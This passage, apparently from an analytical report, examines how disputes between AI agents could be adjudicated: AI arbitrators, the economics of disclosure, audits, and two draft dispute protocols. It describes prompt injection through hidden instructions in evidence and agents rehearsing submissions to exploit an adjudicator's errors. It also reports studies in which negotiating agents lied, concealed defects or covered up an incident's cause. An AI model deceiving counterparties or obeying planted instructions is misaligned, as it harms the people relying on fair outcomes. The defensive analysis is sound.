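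The court rejected the argument that the arbitrator had misapplied the law on deadlines, because a legal error is not enough to annul an award. But it inferred from the false citations that he had probably delegated his authority to an AI tool, without requiring expert evidence that he had used one. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, later gave a different account to *Global Arbitration Review*. He said he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. If so, the AI did not decide the case, and the court's inference went too far. The award would still have been open to challenge, because the court reasoned that checking the citations properly might have led him to reconsider. The health body, which had won the arbitration, now has to repeat it because of the arbitrator's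 mistake.

The ruling does not forbid arbitrators to use AI. The court compared acceptable help to a research assistant's, and suggested that an award might be upheld if the AI had played a minor part or the issue was less important. An arbitrator who keeps a record of what the software did would find it much easier to defend an award.

The American case *LaPaglia v. Valve* attracted attention for raising the same issue but did not resolve it. A customer of the video game company Valve asked a federal court in California to cancel an award, alleging that the arbitrator had relied on AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) quotes the main arguments. The award contained statements about the games industry that nobody had put in evidence, including a claim that Roblox, a platform popular with children,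 had succeeded with horror elements. A law clerk asked ChatGPT about the paragraph on Roblox, and it replied that the style suggested AI.

The facts from outside the record were reasonable grounds for suspicion, though people also add facts from memory. ChatGPT's opinion was very weak evidence, because language models can't reliably tell who wrote a short passage. Valve replied that this was the only purported evidence, and that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned the customer's own lawyer in the arbitration for citations fabricated by AI. In December 2025, the court dismissed the case without ruling on the use of AI, because the amount in dispute did not exceed the $75,000 threshold for this kind of case in federal court. A $600 award would also fall below that threshold, so federal courts may rarely consider AI decisions in small disputes.

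In both cases, the complaint was that a human arbitrator had used AI without telling the parties. The legal position could be different if both principals agree beforehand that software will decide. The main US arbitration law, the Federal Arbitration Act, dates from 1925 and generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. Law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that it is questionable whether the Act would cover an award that no human had approved. David Horton, another law professor, pointed out that courts have very few grounds to overturn an award and generally can't examine the reasoning. He doubted that one invented citation would be enough to overturn one.

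Other countries' rules differ. In France only a natural person can serve as an arbitrator, according to Mayer Brown, so a decision by software alone would probably not count as an arbitral award there. In England, a party that complains of a serious irregularity must also show that the irregularity caused substantial injustice, so a false citation that did not affect the result might not be enough for the complaint to succeed.

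California has considered a stricter rule. An earlier version of SB 574 would have prohibited arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, which would have made the AAA's tool virtually unusable, according to Daily Journal's *AI in ADR*. The AAA opposed the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The bill still banned delegating decisions when Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* described it as close to enactment. Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom later signed a group of AI laws that included limits on using AI in legal practice. A state ban on AI arbitrators could be challenged in court because federal law limits states' ability to interfere with the basic features of arbitration.

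Escrow makes these questions less urgent. If the escrow agent has to follow the AI's decision, the winner gets the $600 without asking a court to enforce it. The loser would have to sue to get the money back, which few people would do for $600. That makes the system practical, but it also means a biased AI adjudicator could operate for years before a judge examined one of its decisions.

### When the parties can study the judge

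The experiments above used evidence that was not written to influence the models. In a dispute between agents, each side's software may have a lot of information about the adjudicator, and it can produce hundreds of versions of its submission at almost no cost.

Suppose an AI adjudicator correctly rejects a seller's claim for 98% of its possible wordings. If the seller's agent has access to the same model, it can privately test 200 versions, expect to find about four that win, and submit one of those. Against this seller, the adjudicator may be wrong most of the time, even though its measured accuracy is 98%.

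A party can rehearse its submission most easily if its agent runs on the same model as the adjudicator, but any public model allows some rehearsal. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) already offers a tool, the Resolution Simulator, that predicts how an arbitrator might analyse a case from one party's submission. According to Quinn Emanuel, it uses the same analytical approach as the AAA's AI arbitrator. The tool is meant to help lawyers assess their chances before filing, but an agent could use one like it to test one wording after another, unless the provider limited the number of attempts.

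Keeping the adjudicator's model secret would make rehearsal harder, but the parties would then have to trust a system they could not inspect. A compromise is to publish a list of approved models and choose one at random after both sides have submitted their evidence. A submission that exploits a quirk of one model may not work on another, but Kota found that models share many of their errors, so it may still work fairly often.

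An adjudicator that shares a model with one party's agent can also make mistakes without any cheating. If the buyer's agent counted retries in the log as extra late calls, the adjudicator may do the same and consider the buyer's account correct. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 34% of the unanimous answers were wrong, which shows how often one model can repeat its own mistake.

Style is another possible source of bias. Language models used as judges sometimes rate text higher if they or a closely related model wrote it, and they can also favour longer answers or whichever they read first. A small firm with an old agent could lose to a large firm because the large firm's agent writes in a style the adjudicator favours.

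The parties can reduce this bias by removing most of the style from their submissions. Both agents could fill in the same form, giving the number of calls, the number on time, the clock used and references to the evidence, and add at most one page of argument. The service could hide the parties' names and run the case twice, switching the order of the submissions. If the result changes with the order, a person should decide. This test can detect a preference for the first submission, but not for one side's prose. To check for that, the service could have a third model rewrite both arguments in the same style and then run the case again, though the rewriting might introduce errors.

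### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A dishonest party can also attempt prompt injection against the adjudicator, for example by submitting a document that contains a hidden instruction to rule for the seller. Language models receive both instructions and evidence as text, and sometimes mistake one for the other. An adjudicator is particularly exposed because it has to read documents from people who may want to mislead it.

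Several precautions make an attack harder:

- Ordinary software can process the logs. If a field should contain a number, the program rejects anything else, and no language model has to read the raw file.
- The service can convert each document into an image or plain text of what a person would see, which removes some kinds of hidden text.
- One model can read the documents and fill in a fixed form, while a second model decides the case from the form. An attack on the first model might still produce a false entry, but the hidden text would not reach the second.
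- Each side can receive a full copy of the other's evidence. The buyer's agent has a strong reason to search the seller's files for hidden instructions.
- The adjudicator should be able to do nothing except choose from a short list of rulings. An attack that succeeds might then affect the $600, but not the rest of the escrow account.

The parties could also agree that anyone who plants such instructions loses a bond. A person would have to examine the accusation, because odd text can get into a file by accident, and one party might tamper with a copy to frame the other. Hashes that both sides exchanged when they submitted the files would show whether the copy had changed.

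These precautions don't protect against visible text that is merely misleading. If the seller's agent writes that cloud contracts always measure time at the server, no filter will remove the sentence, because it is an ordinary argument that overstates the facts. Either the buyer's agent must answer it or the adjudicator must check it.

In the translation case, a short program can compare the two logs, so a language model doesn't have to read 100,000 entries from either side. The model would only have to decide which clock "within 200 milliseconds" refers to, using the contract, the messages between the agents and a page of argument from each side. A human reviewer could read all of this in ten minutes.

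## Will opposing agents reveal evidence that hurts their own side?

A program can compare the two logs only if both agents hand them over. A seller's agent has little reason to volunteer a log full of late calls, and its principal might well object if it did. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s. They first found that, under certain conditions, a seller gains nothing by hiding bad news, because buyers will guess the reason for the silence.

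### Why silence can be as bad as a confession

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can be as vague as it likes, but can't lie. If it promises "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If it promises nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty.

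The same reasoning applies to the translation service. Suppose the buyer is deciding how much to pay for another month and will pay more for a higher on-time rate. The true rate is between 90% and 98%, with every value equally likely, and the buyer knows the seller has an accurate log.

1. If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would expect the average, 94%. A seller with a rate above 94% would therefore get a better price by showing its log.
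2. Once those sellers show their logs, a silent seller must be between 90% and 94%, or 92% on average. Sellers above 92% now gain by disclosing.
3. The average for silent sellers falls to 91%, then to 90.5%, and so on.
4. In the end, only a seller at exactly 90% has nothing to gain from disclosure.

Economists call this process *unravelling*. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal data but not misreport it. The salesman can always disclose everything, so the report he chooses must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so concealing data can't raise some estimates without lowering others. Since it never lowers any, the buyer ends up with the same estimate as if the salesman had hidden nothing.

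The adjudicator can resolve a dispute over the refund with only one inference. Any seller that met the 95% target would show its log and keep the $600, so a seller that withholds its log must have missed the target. The adjudicator doesn't need to know whether the true rate was 94% or 90%. The tribunal in *Moffatt* reasoned similarly when it drew an adverse inference from the airline's failure to provide the fare.

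Both articles assume that any details sellers give are true, for example because buyers can check them later. For qualities that are too hard to check, Grossman suggests a warranty against an event that everyone can easily observe, such as a car breaking down. The promised refund for late calls is a kind of warranty, but it works poorly because the event that triggers it is hard to observe.

### When the seller can claim that there is no log

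Milgrom points out that the buyer in his proof has the unusual power to verify, in effect, the statement "I have reported everything I know." In practice, a seller can claim that a storage failure destroyed its log. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm the business. One explanation is that investors can't tell a manager who has no information from one who is hiding it.

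Suppose that 20% of sellers really have lost their logs, whatever their on-time rates. Let *t* be the cutoff, in percentage points above 90, below which sellers that still have a log pretend to have lost it. The silent group then contains two kinds of seller:

- sellers with no log, who are 20% of the total and average 4 points above 90
- sellers hiding a log, who are 80% × *t*/8, or 0.1*t*, of the total and average *t*/2 points above 90

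A seller exactly at the cutoff gets the same price whether it discloses or not, so *t* must equal the average of the silent group:

*t* = (0.2 × 4 + 0.1*t* × *t*/2) / (0.2 + 0.1*t*)

This simplifies to *t*² + 4*t* − 16 = 0, so *t* is about 2.5. A seller that still has its log will therefore claim to have lost it if its rate is below about 92.5%, and almost a third of these sellers have rates that low. If only 1% of logs were really lost, the cutoff would fall to 90.7%.

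Lost logs also make an adverse inference less fair. In the refund dispute, every seller that met the target and still has its log will show the log, so the silent sellers are those that missed the target and those that met it but lost their logs. With the same numbers, about one in nine silent sellers met the target and would lose $600 because of a storage failure.

The parties can remove the excuse in advance. The nightly hashes from the first section would stop the seller from later denying that it had a log. The contract can also make the seller responsible for losing the log, even if the cause is a real storage failure.

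### When disclosure costs more than the dispute

Even a seller with a good log may prefer to keep it private, because it could reveal how many servers the seller runs or when it is short of capacity. If a rival could use those details to take $800 worth of business, a seller with 96.2% of calls on time would do better to refund the $600 than share the log. The buyer would then be wrong to treat the seller's silence as proof of a shortfall.

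*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces this explanation to earlier work by Jovanovic and Verrecchia, in which disclosure has a fixed cost. Suppose the cost in the renewal example is equivalent to one percentage point of the on-time rate. A seller at 92% that discloses is left with the equivalent of 91%. If it stays silent along with every seller below it, the buyer assumes 91%, the average of 90 and 92. Sellers below 92% would be left with less than 91% if they disclosed, so they stay silent.

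Bertomeu and colleagues combine the two explanations by giving each seller a disclosure cost that only the seller knows. The cost is zero for a seller that has its log at hand and infinite for one that has lost it, and other sellers' costs may be anywhere in between. The buyer can't tell how much of a seller's silence is due to the cost and how much to bad results.

But costs don't always prevent unravelling. If very bad results are common enough, buyers will think so poorly of silent sellers that mediocre sellers will pay to show their logs. Bertomeu and colleagues also tested their model on companies' earnings forecasts and found that managers volunteered a substantial amount of bad news, which models with a fixed cost rule out.

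### Two interested parties and one adjudicator

Unravelling depends on the decision-maker being suspicious of silence. In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between the parties can make up for a naive decision-maker. If the parties have opposing interests and the same verifiable evidence, whichever side a mistake would hurt can correct it. The decision-maker will then reach the right answer even if it believes everything the parties prove and never asks what they left out.

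The two principals in the translation case have opposing interests, since one gains whatever the other loses, but they don't have the same evidence. If the seller leaves out server times that would hurt its side, the buyer can't supply them. An independent record that both sides can obtain, such as a gateway's log, would bring the dispute much closer to the conditions that Milgrom and Roberts assume.

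An adjudicator could also investigate alone instead of relying on what the parties submit. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds that hearing both parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. It is better because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof effectively.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the seller is equally likely to have kept or broken its promise. The seller has conclusive evidence 90% of the time and the buyer 30% of the time, and each discloses evidence only if it helps their own side. If the seller kept its promise, both sides are silent 10% of the time, when the seller has no evidence. If the seller broke its promise, both are silent 70% of the time, when the buyer has no evidence. When neither side produces evidence, the probability that the seller broke its promise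 is 70/(70 + 10), or 87.5%.

An adjudicator that rules for the buyer in those cases is wrong only when an honest seller has no evidence, which is 5% of all cases. Suppose instead that the adjudicator investigates alone and finds conclusive evidence 60% of the time, the average of the two parties' chances. It must guess in the other 40% of cases and gets half of those wrong, so it errs in 20% of all cases. So an AI adjudicator that searches for its own evidence may do worse than one that asks the better-informed party to prove its case.

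These models assume that evidence can't be forged. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* allows for forgery and argues that evidence can still deter bad behaviour, as long as faking it costs more than producing it honestly. An honest seller can export its log in seconds, while a dishonest one has to change thousands of entries without contradicting the nightly hashes or the buyer's records. If that would cost more than $600, the seller has no reason to try. AI may weaken this protection, because an agent can fake plausible records much more cheaply than a clerk could.

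### How many disputes need checking?

Checking every log thoroughly would be expensive, but random checks can be enough to deter lying. As the first section showed, a lie that gains $600 stops paying at a one-in-four chance of exposure if the liar also faces a $1,800 fine. An auditor whose checks expose every lie can create that chance by checking one dispute in four. With a fine of *F* dollars, the share to check is 600/(600 + *F*), so larger fines allow fewer checks. If each check costs $200, the results are:

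| Fine | Share of disputes to check | Average cost of checks per dispute |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | 50% | $100 |
| $1,800 | 25% | $50 |
| $5,400 | 10% | $20 |

Real checks miss some lies. If a check exposes only 80% of them, the auditor has to check about 31% of disputes to deter lying with a $1,800 fine. If it exposes fewer than a quarter, even checking every dispute is not enough. The detection rate could easily be that low when the seller wrote the only record of the server's times.

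A check can also wrongly find that an honest party lied. Suppose this happens in 2% of checks on honest parties, and the party loses the $600 as well as the fine. With the $1,800 fine, an honest party loses $12 per dispute on average (0.25 × 0.02 × $2,400). With the $5,400 fine, the average is still $12 (0.10 × 0.02 × $6,000), but a wrongly accused company loses $6,000 at once instead of $2,400. A small company might reasonably refuse to deal on those terms.

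The auditor should randomly choose which disputes to check after both agents have submitted their evidence. If an agent can predict which disputes the auditor will check, it can be honest in those and lie in the rest.

### When a liar can come back under a new name

A fine deters a seller from lying only if the seller expects to pay it. Suppose a seller has put up a $200 bond and can register a new company and agent for $50. If an auditor exposes its lie, the seller can abandon its old name and lose $250 instead of $1,800. The auditor would then have to check 600/850, or about 71%, of disputes to make lying unprofitable.

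Returning under a new name also weakens reputation. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, describes a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers maintain quality because they expect future sales to be profitable. A seller that expects to earn $60 a month from a customer for the next 30 months could lose about $1,800 if it cheats, without anyone having to collect a fine. But if it can win the same customer back under a new name, it has almost nothing to lose.

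Linking agents to identified companies makes this harder, though people can also form new companies. A more reliable method is to require, before the deal, a bond as large as the fine, or to hold a newcomer's payments in escrow for longer. Both burden honest newcomers, who can't yet prove their honesty.

### "I'll show you mine if you show me yours"

Each principal might share their logs if they could be sure the other would do the same. In 2023 Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed a way for software agents to make such a promise, which they called conditional information disclosure. Each agent runs a program that can examine the other's program before revealing anything. The seller's program might release its log only if the buyer's program would do the same and then accept a refund calculated from both logs. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, under certain conditions, such promises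 make efficient agreements possible without a mediator.

The agents must be able to read and trust each other's programs. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing the source code of the agents' models may be impractical. It is also hard to predict a large language model's behavior from its code. A simple disclosure program separate from the model would be easier to check, but each side would still need evidence that the other was running it.

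A simpler version needs no source code. The agents exchange hashes of their logs and then swap the logs through a third party, as in the fair exchanges described earlier, but the third party sees both logs in full.

### Revealing only the disputed fact

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that runs a program on data that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using one to sell inventions. An investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but once they have seen it, the inventor can't make them pay. Two AI agents would instead discuss the idea inside the protected environment, which would release the idea and the payment together if they agreed on a price and delete everything if they didn't. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains that the inventor can then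 sensibly tell their agent to disclose everything, because the investor can't take the idea without a deal.

In the translation case, both agents could load their logs into such an environment. A short program would match the calls and output one line, such as "3,400 calls were on time at the server but late on receipt". The seller could no longer cite trade secrets as a reason to refuse, so a refusal would again suggest that its log hurts its case. A seller with such a log would still prefer not to take part, so the contract should require it to.

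The parties have to trust the maker of the processor and check that the right program is running. Attackers have also broken into such environments before. Stephenson and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the secret among machines from different providers, so that *k* providers would have to collude to read it. They then calculate how valuable a secret can be before collusion pays, much as in the audit calculation. If each breach has a probability *p* of detection and a detected provider pays a penalty *C*, the limit is:

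*k* × *C* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 50% chance of detection and a $1,000 penalty, one machine can protect a secret worth up to $1,000, and two machines can protect a secret worth up to $6,000. The formula assumes detections are independent. An earlier line in the derivation instead uses *p*^*k*, the chance of detecting every breach, which would make two machines less safe than one. This appears to be a mistake, since detecting one breach is enough to expose the plot.

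A *zero-knowledge proof* can also keep the log private. It proves mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The seller's agent could prove that the log behind its nightly hashes contains at least 95,000 calls of 200 milliseconds or less, and the buyer's software could check the proof without seeing any entries. The parties would not need special hardware, but they would have to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it. Some versions also require someone to create a secret at the start and destroy it, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs.

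Neither method shows that the log is true, so both are more useful with a log that a third party has signed. The parties should also limit the number of questions, because a buyer who can ask about 95%, 96% and 97% in turn will soon know the rate the seller wanted to hide.

If the principals mainly want a settlement, they could confide in a neutral language model instead. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) places a confidential model between two parties. The model asks about each side's interests and proposes a new agreement, binding only if both accept. This could end the translation dispute without anyone establishing how many calls were late. But the parties have to trust the model and its operator with their secrets, and a party that lies to the model may get a better settlement.

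### How honest are negotiating agents?

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether language models mislead the other side when they negotiate for someone. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models bargain over cheap groceries. In some runs, one agent knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. A judge model, GPT-5.2, rated how honest the informed agents were about their own limits. The scale ran from 0 for outright lies, through 1 for misleading but technically true statements, to 4 for helping the other side even against their own interests. The average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. A second judge model found outright lies more often.

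Misleading the other side did not get agents a better deal. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, a buyer run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70% of the available gains and the seller got 29%. The uninformed agents opened with tough offers, perhaps because they didn't know how unrealistic those offers were, and the informed agents conceded more.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own side's profit. It became a stronger bargainer, but its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points, even though the training did not reward deception itself. One version trained as a seller charged more on average than the item was worth to the buyer. Training agents only to get good deals could therefore make them less honest.

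Other experiments found frequent deception. In *PieArena* (2026), models lied at rates from about 11% for Grok 4 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, and those that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share. According to *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents deceived without anyone telling them they could.

Many of these lies were about how much a party would pay or accept. People often bluff about this, and no log could disprove the bluff. Falsifying a record is more serious, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would alter its log. Hiding a known defect is closer to the translation case. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), every model that played a car seller withheld a known transmission fault from buyers.

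Agents can also reveal too much. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested agents on 1,764 consumer negotiations over matters such as refunds and deposits, and found that 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty to the agent's own principal. In runs with simple rule-based agents, a single sentence disclosing the principal's limit eliminated everything the principal would have gained. Telling an agent to keep price limits private but never misstate a record is therefore better than just telling it to be open.

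### Two valid records and two different causes

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents with private files worked for different principals. In one scenario, two agents had to report on a security incident. One played the incident commander and had private instructions to cover up the cause, while the other handled the forensic evidence.

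The commander's agent mentioned an event that conflicted with the forensic evidence, but it withheld the deployment record that could have resolved the conflict. The forensic agent noted the disagreement and refused to overwrite its own evidence. Both then filed records that passed validation, although the commander's agent blamed a fault in a content-delivery service and the forensic agent blamed someone outside the network who had misused an access token. Validating each record separately could not show which one was right, or that a third record would have settled the matter.

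The researchers found no run in which an agent fetched a document again or went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. The unravelling argument depends on a counterparty much more suspicious than these agents were. In a dispute over a $428 order, the seller's agent claimed that the delivery postcode matched the buyer's, but the seller's own record showed a different one. The platform's agent noticed that the two sides had given different tracking numbers, but it accepted the postcode claim and held the money instead of refunding the buyer. If it had demanded the seller's record, either the record or a refusal to provide it would have pointed towards a refund.

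Suspicious agents did not always uncover the truth. A shopper's agent that wanted eight tents noticed that a public shipping schedule conflicted with the shop's claim that a factory restock would take 18 days. It asked how many tents were in the warehouse. The shop's agent wouldn't say, and replied that two were left on display. The shopper's agent then gave up, although the shop had 40 tents.

Some false claims were probably mistakes. Agents working on legal documents reported that files were "not provided" when another agent had them and nobody had asked for them. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that an outsider can't distinguish this from deliberate concealment without logs of each agent's actions. Careless agents make Dye's problem worse, because a seller's agent that says it has no log might be lying, might be right or might not have looked.

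The researchers built these scenarios to bring out failures, and they don't claim to measure how often such failures happen in real deals. But an automatic check worked better in another scenario, where the procedure required a numerical test before one agent could accept an AI model that another had trained. The first version failed by a wide margin, and the release went ahead only after later versions matched exactly. A contract for the translation service could likewise require software to compare the two logs every night, even if neither agent suspected a problem.

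## What do the proposed dispute protocols for agents specify?

A contract can require the seller to hand over its log, but the agents still need a procedure their software can follow. Two authors have published detailed proposals. In *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), Vivek Kotecha of the company Consulate describes how agents could file a claim, exchange evidence and receive a decision. In *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), short for Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, Ben Stone of SwarmSync.AI also sets fees, deadlines and rules about who may file.

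Both are *Internet-Drafts*, documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months unless the author renews them. Neither is an IETF standard. The IETF's page for Stone's draft lists it as an individual submission with no place in the standards process. Both authors have a commercial interest in their drafts, because their companies would provide services that the drafts call for.

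### Kotecha's protocol

In the translation case, Kotecha's procedure would work roughly like this:

1. The buyer's agent files a claim with an online dispute service. The claim identifies the parties, the contract, the amount and the method of resolution they agreed on, such as arbitration or a decision by a technical expert.
2. The service notifies the seller's agent, which admits or denies each part of the claim. It can also make a counterclaim.
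3. Both agents submit evidence.
4. A panel of people, AI systems or both decides the case. Every member signs the award.
5. The service sends the award to both sides as a data file for their software and a PDF for people.

The second step could save a lot of work. If the seller admits that there were exactly 100,000 calls, nobody has to investigate whether its log left some out.

Kotecha defines five types of evidence: system logs, contracts, communications, financial records and expert reports. Each item needs a hash, a timestamp and the submitting party's signature. But "system logs" covers both the seller's log and an independent gateway's log, and the draft has no rule for weighting one above the other.

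The service also keeps a *chain of custody*, a hash chain of every event in the case. This would make it possible to detect whether a seller replaced its log after submitting it. But the chain starts when the buyer files, so it can't reveal edits the seller made before then. The instructions for building the chain also contain a mistake. Each event includes its own hash, which is supposed to cover everything in the event except the signature, so the hash would have to cover itself. Programmers will have to choose what else to leave out, and services that choose differently will reject each other's chains.

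Kotecha's sample claim is also about a service whose response time "exceeded 200ms threshold". Like the translation contract, it does not specify whose clock measured the time.

Kotecha promises legally binding awards in the draft but leaves the rules of procedure, the fees, the AI adjudicators' methods and enforcement to others. The draft also refers to a "Federal Dispute Act", which does not exist. This was presumably the Federal Arbitration Act before someone replaced "arbitration" with "dispute" throughout the text.

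The draft expired on 17 April 2026, and there is no sign of a renewed version. Consulate could still use the protocol, since expiry affects only the document's status at the IETF.

### What Stone leaves to code

Stone's starting point is that a signed, hash-chained record can prove what an agent did without proving that it did what its principal wanted. He therefore divides disputes into two classes:

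- Code decides *cryptographic* disputes. These include a broken hash chain, an expired permission, timestamps in an impossible order, an agent that exceeded its mandate, and a record that an oracle's data contradicts.
- Arbitrators decide *semantic* disputes, which are about poor quality, unclear terms, late performance or work that meets the terms but is unfit for its purpose.

This differs from the distinction between facts and meaning. In the April version of his draft, Stone tried to match the two by sending factual disputes to code and disputes over terms to arbitrators. The September version drops that rule, which is an improvement. Whether 3,400 calls arrived late is a question of fact, but code can't choose between two logs if both are intact and correctly signed.

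An independent gateway could move the translation dispute into the first class, because the gateway's log might count as oracle data that contradicts the seller's record. But the gateway's times will always differ a little from the server's, so the parties would have to define how large a difference counts as a contradiction.

### What the principals sign in advance

Before an agent makes deals under Stone's protocol, its principal signs an *Arbitration Mandate*, which specifies the pool of arbitrators, the governing law, the fees and what happens to the money if the arbitrators miss their deadline. The principal can replace the mandate later, but not for deals already under way, so a party that expects to lose can't switch to a friendlier forum. Each principal signs its own mandate, though, and the draft does not explain what happens if the buyer's and seller's mandates conflict.

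In April, Stone presented this mandate as the written agreement that the Federal Arbitration Act requires. He now writes that its legal effect depends on the facts and the jurisdiction, and tells companies to get a legal opinion.

The parties also attach *acceptance criteria* to the purchase, written as checks that software can run. A check can test whether the delivered work matches a text pattern or has the right data structure, or it can run a function the parties have identified by its hash. The parties can also mark a requirement as needing review. For the translation service, a function could check the 95% target, but the criteria would also have to name the log the function reads.

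Few principals will write such functions themselves. Stone requires every service to offer a tool that turns ordinary language into checks, but he does not specify how it should work. He warns that without a good tool, the protocol would not be economical for deals under $10. He also puts the criteria in AP2's cart mandate, which the current version of AP2 has replaced.

### Who may file, and how a ruling takes effect

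Kotecha's protocol lets an agent file a claim, whereas Stone lets it only *flag* a problem, in a message of at most one kilobyte that has no legal effect. The principal, or a delegate such as its compliance team, must then decide whether to file. He bases this on the legal view that the principals are the parties to a contract and the agents only carry it out. The rule should also prevent two badly designed agents from filing thousands of claims against each other overnight. However, it relies on somebody at the buyer's company reading the flag in time.

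An arbitrator's ruling leaves the original record unchanged. It contains the record's hash, a verdict (refund, release or a split) and the time of signing. When software later works out who should get the money, it applies the latest valid ruling on that record. Suppose the seller's record shows a successful month but the panel orders a refund. The escrow service follows the panel, and anyone can still read both the seller's record and the ruling. This is better than letting an adjudicator edit the log, because a court or an auditor may want to see both.

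### The $600 dispute, step by step

Stone's draft covers only deals between US businesses, so suppose the buyer and seller are both American companies. Their deal would fall into his middle tier, which goes up to $1,000. (The lowest tier allows no disputes, and disputes over larger deals go to human arbitrators.)

1. The buyer has 72 hours to dispute the delivery. If the month ends on a Friday night, the time presumably runs out on Monday night, and the seller then gets the $600.
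2. A manager files and pays a fee of 10% of the price, or $60.
3. A random draw selects a panel of AI arbitrators from the pool.
4. Both sides submit evidence, up to 10 megabytes in total. At 100 bytes per call, one log of 100,000 calls would use all of this, so the parties would have to compress their logs.
5. The panel has four hours to rule.
6. The losing side has 12 hours to appeal, for a fee of $90. The appeal panel's ruling is final.

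The draft requires the money to stay in escrow for seven days at this tier but does not define when the seven days begin. If they began at payment, the seller would receive the money three weeks before anyone knew the monthly result.

### When does filing pay?

A buyer that wins the dispute gets the fee back. A buyer that loses forfeits half the fee if it offered new evidence. If it offered none and the original record was upheld, the claim counts as frivolous and the buyer forfeits the whole fee.

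Let *q* be the buyer's chance of winning. If a loss costs the full $60, filing pays on average when:

*q* × 600 − (1 − *q*) × 60 > 0

This gives 660*q* > 60, so *q* must be above 1/11, or about 9%. If a loss costs only $30, the condition becomes 630*q* > 30, and *q* must be above 1/21, or about 5%. The lower figure probably applies here, because the buyer would submit its own log as new evidence. Since the fee is a fixed percentage, the thresholds are the same for any price from $10 to $1,000. For a $2 purchase, the minimum fee of $1 raises the first threshold to 33%.

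The loser also owes the arbitrators 2% of the price, here $12. This fee raises the two thresholds to 10.7% and 6.5%. Under the draft, the fee comes from "the losing party's escrow", but a losing buyer has no money left in escrow.

So the fee discourages few claims other than hopeless ones. To prevent harassment, Stone also suggests limiting each principal's disputes to 0.5% of its transactions over the past 30 days. This safeguard is much stricter than the fee, perhaps by accident. If applied literally, it would prevent a company with fewer than 200 transactions in that time from filing any disputes.

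The refund rules also discourage honest withdrawals. Suppose the buyer reads the seller's log and realises that its own agent counted retries twice. If it withdraws at this stage, it gets back only 25% of the fee and loses $45. If it continues and loses, it forfeits $30 and owes the arbitrators $12, a total of $42, so pressing a claim it knows to be wrong is $3 cheaper than dropping it.

The seller pays no fee and puts up no bond. If it lies and the panel catches it, it pays the $600 it already owed, plus $12. By the calculation in the first section, lying is profitable unless the chance of being caught is above 98%.

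### A booking in the wrong Portland

In Stone's one worked example, a small company asks its agent for a hotel in Portland without naming the state. The agent spends $250 on a room in Maine, but the company wanted Oregon. The AI panel finds that the request was ambiguous and that the agent's choice was reasonable. It returns $175 to the company and gives the hotel $75. The company also forfeits half of its $25 fee.

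This is an odd example to promote the protocol with, because the facts are not in dispute. The hotel provided the room that the agent booked. Nothing in the example suggests that the hotel knew about the mistake, yet it bears 70% of the cost of the customer's vague instruction. Future arbitrators would also have to follow this ruling in similar cases or explain why their case was different.

The translation contract is just as vague about whose clock determines whether a call is late. If a panel treated it the same way, the buyer would get $420 and lose $30 of its fee, a net gain of $390, without anyone having established how many calls were late. A buyer that expects such compromises should file a dispute almost every time.

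### Contradictions in Stone's draft

The draft has conflicting rules for what happens if the AI panel misses its four-hour limit. A table specifies a refund to the buyer. The text after the table forbids treating a missed deadline as a decision on the merits unless the parties agreed to that in advance, and it recommends holding the money and appointing new arbitrators. The table is probably left over from the April version, which required a refund. Still, two companies could build software from the same draft, and one system could refund the $600 while the other holds it. The newer rule is better because an automatic refund would give the buyer a reason to overload the arbitrators' servers to make them miss the deadline.

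The draft also doesn't make clear how many arbitrators must agree. It describes the first panel as "3 of 5", but gives four of five as the threshold for overriding a record. If the panel votes three to two for a refund, either side could claim to have won.

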